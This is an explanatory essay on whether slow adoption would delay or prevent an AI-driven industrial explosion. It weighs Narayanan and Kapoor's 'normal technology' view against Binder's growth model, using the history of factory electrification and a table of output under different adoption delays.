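Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy substantially, but over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products and getting firms to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A company may release a new model overnight, but a hospital or factory still has to learn where it fails, change how people work and satisfy regulators.

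They also distrust comparisons of how quickly people try a technology. In a 2024 survey they cite, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The main historical example is the slow electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920.

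In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned long overhead shafts connected to every machine by belts. The machines had to stand near the shafts, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, but few owners wanted to abandon a building that still worked.

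A humanoid in an existing factory is a bit like the large motor on the old shafts, since it replaces a person and leaves the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains would come from factories designed for robots, which firms would have to build. But David found that fast-growing industries electrified earlier because they were building new plants anyway, and in an industrial explosion nearly all construction would be new plants.

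In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. But this average includes many poor countries, and it is measured from invention, when the technology may still have been crude. The leading industrial countries adopted technologies sooner, and newer technologies have spread faster than old ones.

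Besiroglu, who has since started a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that calling the effect of AI an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". More intelligence alone may not transform the economy, just as engines alone did not. Others think AI is already an exception to the historical pattern. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* podcast, an Epoch researcher described its spread so far as "extraordinarily fast" and saw few of the obstacles that people had predicted. That spread has mostly involved software that people can use on computers they already own, whereas robots need site surveys and safety tests.

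### Does slow adoption prevent the explosion or only delay it?

Binder thinks slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He argues that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects firms to hire AI workers much as they hire skilled people, without having to learn a new technology first. If one state or country bans robots, its neighbours can build the factories and take the profits.

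Large-scale automated construction may start some time after the arrival of AI that can do the thinking. How much this delay matters depends on how far ahead one looks. The table below uses Binder's figure of 4.3 years for the first doubling of output and assumes that each later doubling takes 2.3 years.

| Delay | Output after 5 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times today's | About 230 times |
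| 3 years | Less than 1.4 times | About 90 times |
| 10 years | No gain from automation | 11 times |
| 15 years | No gain from automation | 2.5 times |
| 45 years | No gain from automation | No gain from automation |

The largest numbers are unreliable as forecasts because technology, prices and energy sources would all change long before output grew 200-fold. Real adoption would also be gradual, with some firms building automated factories years before others.

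Over a few months, the two views predict nearly the same thing. In Binder's model, energy production takes years to double even without any delay. Within a few months, AI could change the work existing robots do and the advice people get on the job, but most firms would still be testing both.

Over five years, the delay affects the model's results more than almost anything else. A three-year delay, which would be very short by historical standards, removes most of the gain. Three years is a large part of the five years after such an AI arrives, which is the period that matters for how quickly a sudden advance would reach factories. Binder is right, however, that three years is short compared with the uncertainty over when the AI will arrive.

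Over twenty years, Binder's argument is much stronger. Even after a ten-year delay, output grows 11-fold. Growth within two decades would be large unless adoption took at least 15 years or so, or people remained essential to a large share of the work.

Slow adoption might also lengthen every round of growth, rather than delay it once, if each new generation of factories needed a year of testing, approval and adjustment. Binder's model can represent this as a longer construction lag. With a one-year lag and only 30% of GDP invested, energy production in the model still doubles within seven years. That is slower than in his central case but several times faster than American manufacturing is growing now.

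Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI systems and more and more jobs to consist of supervising them. Binder asks what would follow if machines could do everything that production requires. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen.
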